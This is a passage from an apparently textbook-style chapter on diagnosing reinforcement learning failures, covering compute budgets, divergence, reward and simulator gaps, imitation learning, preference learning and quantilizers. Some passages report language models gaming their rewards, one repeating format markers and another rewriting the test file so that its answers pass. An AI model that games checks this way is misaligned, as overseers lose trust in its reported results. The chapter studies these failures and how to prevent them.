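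However, whether a choice affects the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. The researchers combined their best choices and then undid one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Even the extra precision made little difference to the smaller language model in this test, though it still helped a larger one. The ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three repeats of the full recipe, so smaller differences between methods could be chance.

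The longest run trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. This is useful for planning a budget, but predicting the effect of doubling the training is a fairly easy test when the curve is already flattening. The fit applies only to a fixed language model and set of training problems, and it usually leaves out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which are too irregular.

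### Dividing a fixed budget

A team that knows how much computation it has must still decide how to use it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide the total number of answers into three factors:

total answers = problems per batch × answers per problem × updates.

With 32 problems per batch, a budget of about a million answers allows 4,096 updates with 8 answers per problem, or 64 updates with 512. Sampling more answers per problem gives a less noisy estimate of which ones to favour, but leaves fewer updates to improve the policy.

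Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such divisions on three language models. The best number of answers per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easy problems, which the untrained language model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 answers eventually did best, and 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems, which it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number levelled off sooner.

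Extra answers made success more consistent on easy problems and, on hard ones, included rare solutions that smaller groups would have missed. The exact numbers depended on the language model and the problems, so 512 is an example, and a team should find its own value in smaller runs.

The number of problems per batch mattered much less, within a broad range. When hardware limits the total batch, Cheng and colleagues recommend more problems for a small budget and more answers per problem for a large one. Khatri and colleagues found that splitting the batch differently between problems and answers had almost no effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 answers per problem, while Cheng and colleagues tried up to 2,048.

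### How too little training shows

The simplest sign of too little training is a learning curve that is still rising when the training budget runs out. In the example above, stopping at 2,000 hours would give up half of the possible gain. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because an S-shaped curve also starts flat, and the curve stays flat while a learner has not yet found a sparse reward. A policy can also keep improving on one test after it has stopped improving on others. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, success on the held-out training problems kept rising after other benchmarks had stalled.

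Another sign is that repeated runs end with very different policies. Each run has a *random seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the network's initial weights. Wu (2024), in *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers typically report five runs or fewer, and recommends 10 to 20. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 15 points either way with five runs of each, and about 6 with 20.

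Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. Wu cites a simple navigation task on which a standard method fails to learn well in about 5% of runs. An experimenter would see no failures 77% of the time with five runs, and 36% of the time with 20. Wu also suggests averaging only the middle half of the results, which gives a steadier estimate of typical performance but hides rare failures.

A warehouse operator needs only one good policy, so it can train five and keep the best if a fresh test confirms the result. That policy's score overstates the method's usual performance, because the best of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The next training run, perhaps for a new floor plan, will probably do worse.

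Training can also collapse after a promising start. Cheng and colleagues found different causes on easy and hard problems. The language model's answers to easy problems quickly became too similar and learning stalled, while on hard problems a bonus for variety could make the answers increasingly random and long. They therefore used the variety bonus, and a penalty for moving away from the original language model, only on easy problems.

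### When more training makes the estimates worse

Value estimates can diverge when a learner combines function approximation, *bootstrapping* (updating one estimate from another instead of from a complete return) and *off-policy* data (data from a different policy than the one being learned). The endless aisle, where the estimate for slow driving grew without limit, had all three.

A smaller example shows what each contributes. Suppose every bay is closed, so carrying parcels is worth nothing, but the robot estimates its future return as w points per parcel on board. It starts with w = 1. The records contain only the step in which a robot with one parcel picks up a second, for a reward of 0. At γ = 0.99, the estimate for one parcel is w and its target is 0.99 × 2w. If each update moves w a tenth of the way to the target, w becomes

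w + 0.1 × (1.98w − w) = 1.098w.

After 100 updates, w is about 11,500. Raising the estimate for one parcel raises its target by nearly twice as much, so the estimate never reaches the target.

Removing any one of the three stops the growth:

- **With a table**, the estimate for two parcels stays at 2, and the estimate for one parcel rises to 1.98 and stops. Both are wrong, but neither grows further.
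- **Without bootstrapping**, the target is the actual return, 0, so w shrinks by 10% at each update.
- **With data from the robot's own complete runs**, the records also show that a robot with two parcels earns nothing before the shift ends. This second update lowers w by more than the first raises it, and w shrinks by about 30% per run.

The combination doesn't always cause divergence. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games in the 2010s, used all three and often learned well. It computed its targets with a copy of the network that it refreshed only occasionally. In the parcel example, such a copy would slow the growth but not prevent it, because w could still nearly double between refreshes.

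Methods such as GRPO avoid this failure because they compare the rewards of complete answers and don't bootstrap. But they are sensitive to small differences between the policy that wrote an answer and the policy being trained on it, which they correct for by importance sampling. If the two policies' probabilities differ by 0.1% at every token, always in the same direction, the importance ratio for a 10,000-token answer is wrong by a factor of about 22,000. This helps to explain why a more precise final layer could matter so much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that even moderately outdated answers can destabilise training, though Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they allowed answers to be up to eight updates old. Their recipe limits the weight of each token, so a few extreme ratios cannot dominate an update.

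## Finding out which requirement is missing

A missing parcel can result from a bad reward, an inaccurate simulator or a search that stopped too soon, and the failure alone rarely shows which. A team can find the cause by replacing one part at a time with something more trustworthy: human judgement for the written reward, the real warehouse for the simulator, and a stronger search or a hand-built policy for the result of training.

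In his lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng explains how to find out why an autonomous helicopter flies much worse than a human pilot. Its controller was trained in a simulator to minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly outside it, the simulator is at fault. If it also flies badly in the simulator, the next step is to compare its cost with the human pilot's. If the human's cost is lower, the learning algorithm failed to minimise the cost. If the human's cost is equal or higher, the cost function is wrong, because the human flies better.

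### Four scores and three gaps

Suppose the warehouse robot's written reward is one point whenever the scanner at the right bay registers the parcel. The team scores 100 deliveries at a time, changing one thing in each row:

| Policy | Where it ran | How it was scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Simulator | Written reward | 99 |
| Trained | Simulator | Written reward | 95 |
| Trained | Warehouse | Written reward | 60 |
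| Trained | Warehouse | People's judgement | 35 |

The scores of 99 and 95 differ only in the policy used, so the 4-point gap indicates a shortage of computation. Only the surroundings change between the scores of 95 and 60, so the environment model accounts for those 35 points. Only the scoring changes between 60 and 35, so the reward accounts for the last 25. In the earlier loss bound, 2e + o, the computation gap is part of o and the other two gaps are part of e. Ng's test would identify only the simulator as the problem, because the robot does well there and badly in the warehouse. Measuring all three gaps shows that the reward also needs work.

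Small samples can make these gaps unreliable. With 100 real deliveries, the score of 60 has a margin of error of about 10 points. The computation gap of 4 has a margin of about 5 points if each policy makes only 100 simulated deliveries, but about half a point with 10,000, which a simulator can easily run. People should judge the same deliveries that the scanner counted, without knowing its results. If every proper delivery was also scanned, this gives the reward gap a margin of about 8 points, compared with 13 if they judge a separate 100 deliveries.

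### Why the computation gap is only a minimum

The hand-built policy may not be the best possible in the simulator. Here the score can't exceed 100, so the trained policy is between 4 and 5 points short of the best. Without such a limit, the comparison shows only the minimum shortfall. If the hand-built policy makes 19 deliveries an hour and the trained one 18, the best policy might make 30. If the hand-built policy does worse than the trained one, the comparison doesn't show whether more computation would help.

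However, the alternative only has to be better than the trained policy for the comparison to reveal a search fault. Ng (2018) makes this point in *Machine Learning Yearning* about human pilots, who fly well but not perfectly. A team with a planner can also rerun it on saved situations with ten or a hundred times the computation. If it finds plans with much higher predicted returns, the ordinary search stopped too soon. The difference in predicted return is also only a minimum estimate of the shortfall, because the stronger search may miss the best plan too.

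More computation may not close the gap. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the loss caused by imperfect optimisation from the loss that remains because the network can't represent the best policy, and notes that both occur in practice. The team can investigate by training the network to copy the hand-built policy. If the copy also earns 99, the network can represent a better policy than the one training found. If the copy earns less, the network may be too limited, or the copying may have failed.

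### Sorting individual failures

A system can fail for different reasons in different cases, and an average doesn't separate them. Ng recommends examining failures one at a time and comparing the score of the system's output with that of a better alternative. If the scoring is at fault in 95% of failures, improving the search can fix only about 5% of them.

For a planner, the score depends on both the reward and the environment model, so the warehouse team needs an extra step. Suppose an operator finds a better plan for a delivery that went wrong:

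1. The team calculates the predicted return of both plans. If the operator's plan has the higher one, the search missed it.
2. If not, the team runs both plans several times in the warehouse. If the operator's plan earns more of the written reward there, the environment model misjudged at least one of them.
3. If the operator's plan earns no more even in the warehouse, although people prefer it, the reward is wrong.

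Repeating this for 40 failed deliveries shows how often each fault comes first. It does not show that the other faults are absent.

### Gaps that do not add up

The three gaps add up to 64, the full difference between 99 and 35, because each gap starts where the previous one ends. But repairing the simulator will not necessarily add 35 proper deliveries.

Suppose the robot drops parcels from a height instead of setting them down. In the simulator, dropped parcels never bounce or break. In the warehouse, many bounce out of the scanner's range, and others break but still scan. The team could get these results by repairing the faults and retraining the robot:

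| Repair | Proper deliveries out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| The reward also requires an undamaged parcel | 35 |
| Simulated parcels bounce and break like real ones | 50 |
| Both | 95 |

Repairing only the reward changes nothing, because no parcel ever breaks in the simulator. Repairing only the simulator gains 15 deliveries, because the robot learns to keep parcels within range, but the reward still gives it no incentive to keep them intact. Repairing both gains 60. A team that tried repairing the reward first might wrongly conclude that the reward was never a problem.

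The order of measurement also affects the size of each gap. If people had judged recordings of the simulated deliveries, they might have approved all 95, since every parcel landed intact. The reward gap would then have been 0 and the environment gap 60, even though the policy and its faults were the same.

A team can also divide one gap into parts, but here too the size of each gain may depend on which parts the team has already replaced. Ng's slides describe an invented face-recognition system that is 85% accurate. Replacing its stages in turn with perfect answers raises accuracy to 100%, and the largest gain, 5.9 points, comes from perfect face detection. The warehouse team could give the robot exact positions from ceiling cameras to see how much of the environment gap comes from the robot's sensors.

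One fault can also hide another. A weak search may never find that the robot can earn reward by scanning the same parcel repeatedly. Adding computation before fixing the reward would then reduce the number of proper deliveries.

### Adding computation

Another test is to increase the computation several times, perhaps doubling it each time, and record both the measured score and true performance. The usual interpretation is:

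- If true performance rises, the original budget was too small.
- If it levels off, the learner is missing a signal or has reached a ceiling, such as the training ceilings that differ between methods.
- If it falls while the measured score rises, the reward or the environment model is wrong, as in the overoptimisation curves.

Comparing saved versions of the policy can show whether the reward or the environment model is at fault. Suppose a version saved a quarter of the way through training scored 80 on the written reward in the simulator and 70 in the warehouse, and people judged 50 of its deliveries proper. By the end of training, the simulator score had risen to 95 but the warehouse score had fallen to 60. This indicates that the policy learned to exploit errors in the simulator. If the warehouse score had instead risen while the number of proper deliveries fell below 50, the reward would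 be the more likely problem.

*R²PO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, reports an example of a mismatched reward. The training reward checked only that an answer contained certain formatting markers, while the evaluation program required each marker to appear exactly once. The language model learned to repeat one marker, which the training reward did not penalise. The share of answers with format errors rose from 0.125% to 46.6% as training continued, so an evaluation only at the start would have missed the problem.

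### When added computation misleads

The reward can still be flawed when true performance rises, because a proxy often works well until the agent learns to exploit its loophole. The result applies only to the amounts of computation that the team tried.

A plateau may be temporary, as it is before a learner first finds a sparse reward. Ng warns that it is often very hard to tell from the objective whether an algorithm has converged. The team can instead check how many rollouts receive any reward. If none do, the learner probably needs help with exploration before it needs more computation.

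Software faults also produce flat curves. *What Broke & Why* lists six places where people mistake a fault for a failure of the learning algorithm: the data, the reward, the evaluation, the connections between software frameworks, the infrastructure and the configuration. A faulty connection can leave the reward unchanged throughout training without producing an error message. A simple check is to run a successful hand-built policy through the training software. If its deliveries earn no reward, the fault is probably in the software that records the reward.

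A robot that persistently seeks the wrong goal may have a correct reward. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, trained a learner on a 5 × 5 grid, where the goal was eight steps from the start and worth 10 points. There were also two pits, each four steps from the start, and reaching the goal or a pit ended the run. When Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit to 5 points, the learner went to a pit in all ten repeats. Jueng initially interpreted this as reward hacking, but the reward still favored the goal. With γ = 0.95 and a small penalty for each step, going to the goal was worth 6.38 points and going to a pit 4.00. The learner kept ending its runs in the pits, so it rarely learned about the goal.

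With 20 points for a pit, the learner behaved the same way, but now the pit was worth 16.86 points and the reward was wrong. The best policy changed when the pit reward passed 7.77. Jueng distinguished the two cases by calculating the best policy exactly, which is impossible for a large warehouse. Comparing the learned policy with a hand-built one that walks to the goal would have been enough here. The hand-built policy earns 6.38 points in both cases, which is more than the learned policy earns when a pit gives 5 points but less than it earns when a pit gives 20.

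A fall in true performance can also mislead, because forklift drivers may have changed their behaviour between tests. The team should therefore run the early and late versions of the policy during the same period. With a planner, the team should test more than one increase in lookahead, because a deeper search may make worse choices before a still deeper one recovers, as in the trip upstairs. Testing only one increase can make a shortage of computation look like an error in the environment model.

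### Perceived success and true success

A reward can fail by being easy to exploit or by being too weak to learn from. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *SOLE-R1*, a study of robot learning. They trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to estimate from video how far a robot had progressed towards a goal described in words. The estimate was the robot's only reward. They compared this reward with rewards from general-purpose models on 40 tasks, starting the robot from a random policy each time.

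Each task had two measures of success, both averaged over attempts. *Perceived success* was the highest progress that the reward model reported, and *true success* was the highest reward from the task's own scoring. High perceived success with low true success meant that the policy had exploited the reward. If both were low, the reward model had scored the failure correctly but had given the robot too little guidance to improve.

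Rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini models failed mainly because agents exploited them. When SOLE-R1 failed, its reward signals were more often too flat or noisy. SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 rollouts by hand. The main error was seeing success that had not happened in 42% of the failures with GPT-5, but only 9% of those with SOLE-R1. It was missing a brief event, such as a latch opening, in 14% of the failures with GPT-5 and 34% of those with SOLE-R1. The 100 rollouts covered all the methods, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

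Changes to SOLE-R1's training shifted its failures between exploitation and weak guidance. Removing genuine examples of unsuccessful behaviour from the training videos increased exploitation, because the reward model scored a gripper too highly when it was only near its target. Removing the written reasoning about each moment made the reward flatter and noisier, and more failures came from weak guidance. A team that knows which kind of failure it has can therefore choose a more suitable repair.

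Too little training can also cause low perceived and true success. Schroeder and colleagues found that in many of these failures the predicted rewards correlated poorly with the true ones, which supports their explanation. Training the same robot on the true reward with the same budget would be a stronger check. If it still fails, a better reward model alone is unlikely to be enough. In a warehouse, where no program supplies the true reward, people would have to judge a sample of attempts.

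### A faulty prediction or a missing objective

Suppose the robot passes 20 centimetres from a worker. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned environment models, distinguishes two explanations. The reward may contain no penalty for passing close to people, in which case even a perfect prediction would not have prevented the incident. Or the reward may include that penalty, but the environment model predicted a safe distance.

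We can use the planner's log to distinguish these causes. If the planner predicted a distance of 20 centimetres and the reward had no term for distance, the objective was missing. If it predicted 1.5 metres and the reward penalised anything under a metre, the prediction was wrong. If it predicted 20 centimetres, applied the penalty and still went ahead, the penalty was too small or the search missed a safer route.

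The survey traces a failure to the earliest point where something relevant went wrong. If the prediction of 1.5 metres was correct for the worker's position half a second earlier, the fault was the delayed observation, not the rules of motion. Wang and colleagues warn that the cause can't be identified from a collision alone, and that some failures have no single identifiable cause. A full diagnosis needs records of the observations, the estimated state, the predictions for alternative plans, and the actions chosen and carried out.

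The planner's command can differ from the action the robot carries out. Suppose the planner tells the robot to drive forward, but a safety system stops it. If the log keeps only the planner's command, driving forward will appear to have made the robot stop. The team may then blame an accurate environment model, or make it less accurate by retraining it on that record.

A good prediction score doesn't rule out the environment model as the cause of failure either, as the TwoRoom results showed. Rawat reports a 2020 study by Lambert and colleagues in which the correlation between an environment model's fit to the data and the reward earned with it was as low as 0.07 for a simulated running robot. They could also alter the model so that the reward halved while the fit stayed the same. Running the policy in the real system is therefore a better test.

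### Choosing the deciding test

A useful diagnosis predicts what a particular repair will change. *FARL* (2026), which describes an automated system for designing and diagnosing reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. If the reward favours approaching the object without keeping hold of it, a new reward should make the robot hold it longer. If the robot's observations obscure where the target is, better observations should make its movements more accurate. A repair that fails may still work with another learning method or a larger budget.

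The table lists common symptoms with a test that can separate the likely cause from a similar one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confusable cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written reward is high in the simulator but low in the world | Wrong environment model | A real sensor that miscounts the reward | Recount real deliveries by hand under the written rule |
| The written reward is high in the world, but people disapprove | Wrong reward | Judges with different standards | Have two people judge the same deliveries separately |
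| The measured score rises with training while true performance falls | Wrong reward or environment model | A change in the world between tests | Run early and late versions in the same period, and score both by the written reward and by people |
| True performance is still rising when the budget ends | Too little computation | A loophole that training has not yet found | Train longer and keep measuring true performance |
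| The score never leaves zero | Sparse reward | Software fault | Run a successful hand-built policy through the training software |
| The score levels off below that of a hand-built policy | Training stuck on a poor policy | A network that can't represent a better one | Train the network to copy the hand-built policy |
| The robot persistently seeks the wrong goal | Wrong reward | Poor exploration | Compare its score with that of a policy that seeks the right goal |
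| Perceived and true success are both low | Reward too weak to teach | Too little training | Train on the true reward with the same budget |
| The planner ignores a large, distant reward | Lookahead too short | Reward set too low | Extend the lookahead without changing the reward |
| The robot runs into a known hazard | Hazard missing from the reward | Faulty prediction | Check what the planner predicted before it acted |

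## Choosing another method when a requirement cannot be met

Sometimes the missing requirement is known but cannot be supplied, because nobody can write the reward, no simulator is accurate enough, or the robot has to act before any search could finish. Other methods can work without it, but each needs something else instead, such as a skilled person to copy or permission to experiment.

### Copying demonstrations

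In *imitation learning*, a robot learns a job from somebody who does it well, even if nobody can say what reward that person is maximising. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. The records contain only situations that the expert reached, so after one mistake the robot may have no example to copy and make more mistakes.

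*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the harm. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the expert's situations, then over T steps the copy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε on average. This is because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. For example, a robot that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and never finds its way back spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step delivery, but 18.8 in a 200-step delivery. If it recovered at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

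DAgger addresses this by collecting examples of recovery. The robot first learns from the expert's demonstrations and then drives itself. The expert says what they would have done in each situation the robot reached, and the robot retrains on all the examples so far. After enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε now measures errors in the situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 3, the 100-step delivery loses at most about 0.3. But if a mistake drops a parcel down a lift shaft, no expert can recover it, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert throughout training, and the robot has to drive while it is only partly trained.

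*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the extra cost can grow in proportion to T rather than to its square. The copy is trained with a *logarithmic loss*, which penalises it heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. The result holds if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the copy uses one rule, capable of matching the expert, at every step. Suppose a candidate rule departs from the expert somewhere in 5% of deliveries. A hundred demonstrations will expose it 99.4% of the time, however long the deliveries are, and the extra cost of using it would be at most 0.05T. If the expert acts partly at random, the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

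Continuous actions are harder to copy, because the robot can never match a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the errors of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. If each step multiplied an error by 1.1, one millimetre would become 14 metres after 100 steps. In their proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the corrections that work in one make the other unstable. When they simulated a system like this, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

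That system was designed to be difficult. Foster and colleagues imitated a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and found no such growth. Still, the earlier result helps explain two common practices in robotics. One is *action chunking*, in which the robot carries out several actions before looking again. The other is using a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Both reduced the errors in the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, who also prove that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations can prevent the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows up on chunking and deliberately varied demonstrations.

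### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. Such a reward may still apply in situations the expert's records don't cover. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any records, because it makes every policy equally good.

Suppose drivers at a junction always turn left, towards the loading bay. Their reward could be 10 points for being at the bay or 9.9 points for turning left. With γ = 0.99, every route from the junction has the same return under both rewards. The two rewards differ only by a potential-based bonus, and such a bonus can't change which policy is best. But if the warehouse swaps the two aisles, a robot with the bay reward turns right, while a robot with the left-turn reward still turns left and drives away from the bay.

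In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) study this ambiguity when a leader changes the environment in which a follower acts. The warehouse's designers are leaders when they need to predict how drivers will respond to a new policy. The paper proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, observing the follower in sufficiently varied environments can cancel out the ambiguity. The leader's changes provide that variety. In the example, watching the drivers after the aisles were swapped would show which reward was right.

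A more limited approach is to list the possible aims and infer only their weights. Suppose a planner accepts a storage penalty of 4 points to avoid one shortage, but on another day refuses a penalty of 12. The planner must value avoiding a shortage at between 4 and 12 points. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied this idea at the chemical company Dow in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*. They interviewed a planner to get a list of aims, then found the weights that made past production plans as close to optimal as possible. Avoiding shortages and keeping production cycles consistent in length mattered most, and expert interviews supported this. The method can't identify an aim that nobody listed, and it assumes that past plans were nearly the best available. If drivers avoid a shortcut only because a supervisor has forbidden it, someone using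 the method may conclude that they enjoy the longer route.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge a delivery that they couldn't carry out or describe. The usual method shows a reviewer two rollouts, asks which is better, and assumes that the reviewer prefers the first with probability

e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the returns and β measures how consistently the reviewer picks the better one. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. With β = 1, a rollout that is 2 points better wins 88% of the time. Training searches for a reward that makes the recorded choices likely.

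Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, point out that each kind of feedback leaves something undetermined. Comparisons give only relative values, and demonstrations show only what the expert did. Ratings rank rollouts but don't show how strongly the person prefers one to another. An emergency stop shows that something was unacceptable but not what would have been better. Their method treats all four as evidence about one hidden reward, and on simulated tasks it outperformed methods that used only one kind.

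All these methods depend on a formula for how people judge, and the formula can be wrong. Suppose the reviewer considers a near miss worth −2 points and a late parcel worth −1. Near misses are hard to see on the recordings, so the reviewer guesses on 40% of those comparisons. The reviewer then prefers the delivery without a near miss 73% of the time instead of 88%, which under the formula corresponds to a difference of about 1 point. The robot learns that a near miss is about as bad as a late parcel and takes too many risks to save time.

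If the reviewer had guessed equally often on every comparison, all the differences in learned reward would have shrunk, but their order would have stayed the same. A one-sided error is worse because collecting more comparisons reinforces it. For example, if the camera never shows the underside of a parcel, reviewers will prefer robots that drop parcels quickly, and more comparisons will strengthen that preference in the learned reward. Repeating some comparisons with better views can reveal both problems. Even an accurate learned reward is still a proxy, and optimising it too far can worsen performance on the true objective.

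### Combining demonstrations with a verifier

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a verifier, which checks whether an answer passes a test, with demonstrations, which show how people would normally produce it. Its method, VARL, trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish demonstrations from a language model's answers. The reward is the verifier's 1 or 0 multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration, so an answer that fails the test gets a reward of 0 however natural it looks.

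VARL raised accuracy on bug fixing from 50% to 65% and produced small edits like those of human programmers. A model trained on the verifier alone was about as accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program. In story writing, where a language model acted as judge, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. A model trained on the judge alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

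The third task was deliberately flawed: the language model had to return the test file along with its solution to an arithmetic puzzle, so it could earn the reward by rewriting the test. Another language model supplied the demonstrations, 10% of which included a rewritten test. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the model rewrote the test 1% of the time. When the model was trained to copy the demonstrations and then trained on the verifier, it rewrote the test more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the copied policy.

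A calculation suggests why the discriminator helped. If 10% of the demonstrations contain cheating but 96% of the model's answers do, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or about 0.09, and an honest one 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04), or about 0.96. This difference discourages cheating, but it should disappear once cheating is only as common in the model's answers as in the demonstrations, so the calculation doesn't explain why the rate fell as low as 1%. The calculation also suggests that the method would offer little protection if most of the demonstrations contained cheating.

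The discriminator's input also matters. When the input was whole stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. Damani and colleagues instead used summaries of plot, style and tone. They concede that they reduced the instability through engineering effort but did not eliminate it, and that VARL requires both a verifier and a moderate number of demonstrations.

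### Limiting what a suspect reward can do

If the reward is useful but not trustworthy, and the warehouse already has a policy that people accept, a *quantilizer* uses the reward only to choose among actions that policy might have taken anyway. It ranks those actions by proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of them at random. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces this proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there.

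Let D(a) be the probability that the accepted policy chooses plan a, and h(a) the harm that the plan does and the proxy reward overlooks. The accepted policy's expected harm is k = Σ D(a)h(a). The quantilizer sets the probability of every plan outside the best fraction to zero and divides the others by q, so that they add up to 1. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, then

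expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) h(a) = k/q.

With k = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. Suppose the accepted policy chooses equally among 1,000 routes, and one of them knocks over a rack, which counts as a harm of 1. If that route is also the fastest, an optimiser takes it every time. The quantilizer chooses equally among the fastest 100 routes, so it takes the harmful route 1% of the time.

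The bound assumes that the accepted policy causes little harm and that h(a) is at least zero for every plan. If h(a) could be negative, hidden benefits in some plans could cancel hidden harms in others, so the average would look safe even though the quantilizer might keep only the harmful plans. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when hidden benefits have no upper limit, either copying the accepted policy or fully optimising the proxy gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If hidden harms have no upper limit either, only copying has any guarantee.

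The bound also applies only to a single choice. If the robot drew each of 20 moves separately from the best tenth, the factor of 10 could become 10²⁰, so it should draw a whole route at once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to whole policies in small decision processes. Over 1,000 deliveries, the expected number of fallen racks could still reach 10, compared with 1 under the accepted policy.

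A smaller q increases the proxy reward only slightly relative to the added risk. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the best tenth of routes (q = 0.1) averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The best hundredth (q = 0.01) averages 2.67, but its bound on harm is ten times larger. Drawing ten routes from the accepted policy and taking the best has the same bound as q = 0.1, because no route becomes more than ten times as likely, but the average gain is slightly smaller, at 1.54 standard deviations.

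Carey tested quantilizers on a car that had to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed proxy. They did better than reinforcement learning on the proxy in all three, but beat plain copying only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. In pinball, the only test where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than plain copying. One reason may be that they were networks trained on a sample of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that a learned base policy can lose the formal guarantee, and that the small improvement over plain sampling takes a lot of computation.

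### Trials and bandits

When nobody trusts the environment model, the team can experiment in the real warehouse if mistakes there are tolerable. In a *controlled trial*, the team randomly chooses which deliveries use the new policy, so hidden causes, such as how busy an aisle is, affect both groups equally on average. The team needs about 1,400 deliveries under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 93% in successful deliveries. One robot would need 70 hours per policy to make them.

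Robots that share aisles complicate the trial, because a slow robot under the new policy can delay one under the old policy. Randomly assigning whole shifts to one policy or the other avoids most of this interference, but takes longer.

A *bandit method* suits repeated choices whose effects end before the next choice, such as which gripper setting a robot should use. One such method estimates a range for each option's success rate and chooses the option with the highest upper end. Suppose setting A has succeeded 90 times out of 100, so its upper end is about 96%. Setting B has succeeded 8 times out of 10, and with so few trials its range extends to 100%, so the robot tries B. If B reaches 80 successes out of 100, its upper end falls to 88% and the robot returns to A.

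Optimism suits a bandit because a trial can correct an overestimate, whereas learning from fixed records calls for pessimism. A bandit fails when a choice has delayed effects. If it chose driving speeds by how soon each parcel arrived, it would favour the fastest speed, even if that speed drained the battery an hour later.

### Preparing for the worst case

If the team can list the possible conditions but not their probabilities, it can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The table again uses the example of the robot that approaches a gate down a 60-metre aisle and loses 0.05 points per second and 50 points for a collision, but now its brakes may fail.

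| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor | Oily floor | Brakes fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 m/s | 1.5 | 1.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 0.5 m/s | 6 | 6 | 6 | 56 |

If the floor can only be dry or wet, 2 metres a second has the smallest worst-case loss, 1.5 points. If the floor can also be oily, the choice changes to 0.5 metres a second, which loses 6 points a trip. This happens however rare oil is, even though the faster speed would lose only about 2 points a trip on average if 1% of trips met oil. A long list of unlikely conditions therefore makes the robot far too cautious.

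Planning for the worst case can also make the robot reckless. When the list includes brake failure, the worst case at every speed is a collision, so the robot chooses 3 metres a second, which has the smallest worst-case penalty because it wastes the least time before the collision.

*Minimax regret* avoids this second error. It compares each speed with the best speed for the same condition, and chooses the speed whose largest difference, or regret, is smallest. When the brakes fail, no speed does much better than another, so that condition hardly affects the choice. The largest regrets for the three speeds are 49.5, 45.5 and 5 points, so the robot drives at 0.5 metres a second, the speed with the 5-point regret. That is still too cautious if there is never any oil. Before using either rule, the team should remove conditions that measurements can rule out. If it can estimate how often oil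 appears, it should minimise the average cost instead.

### Deciding with little computation

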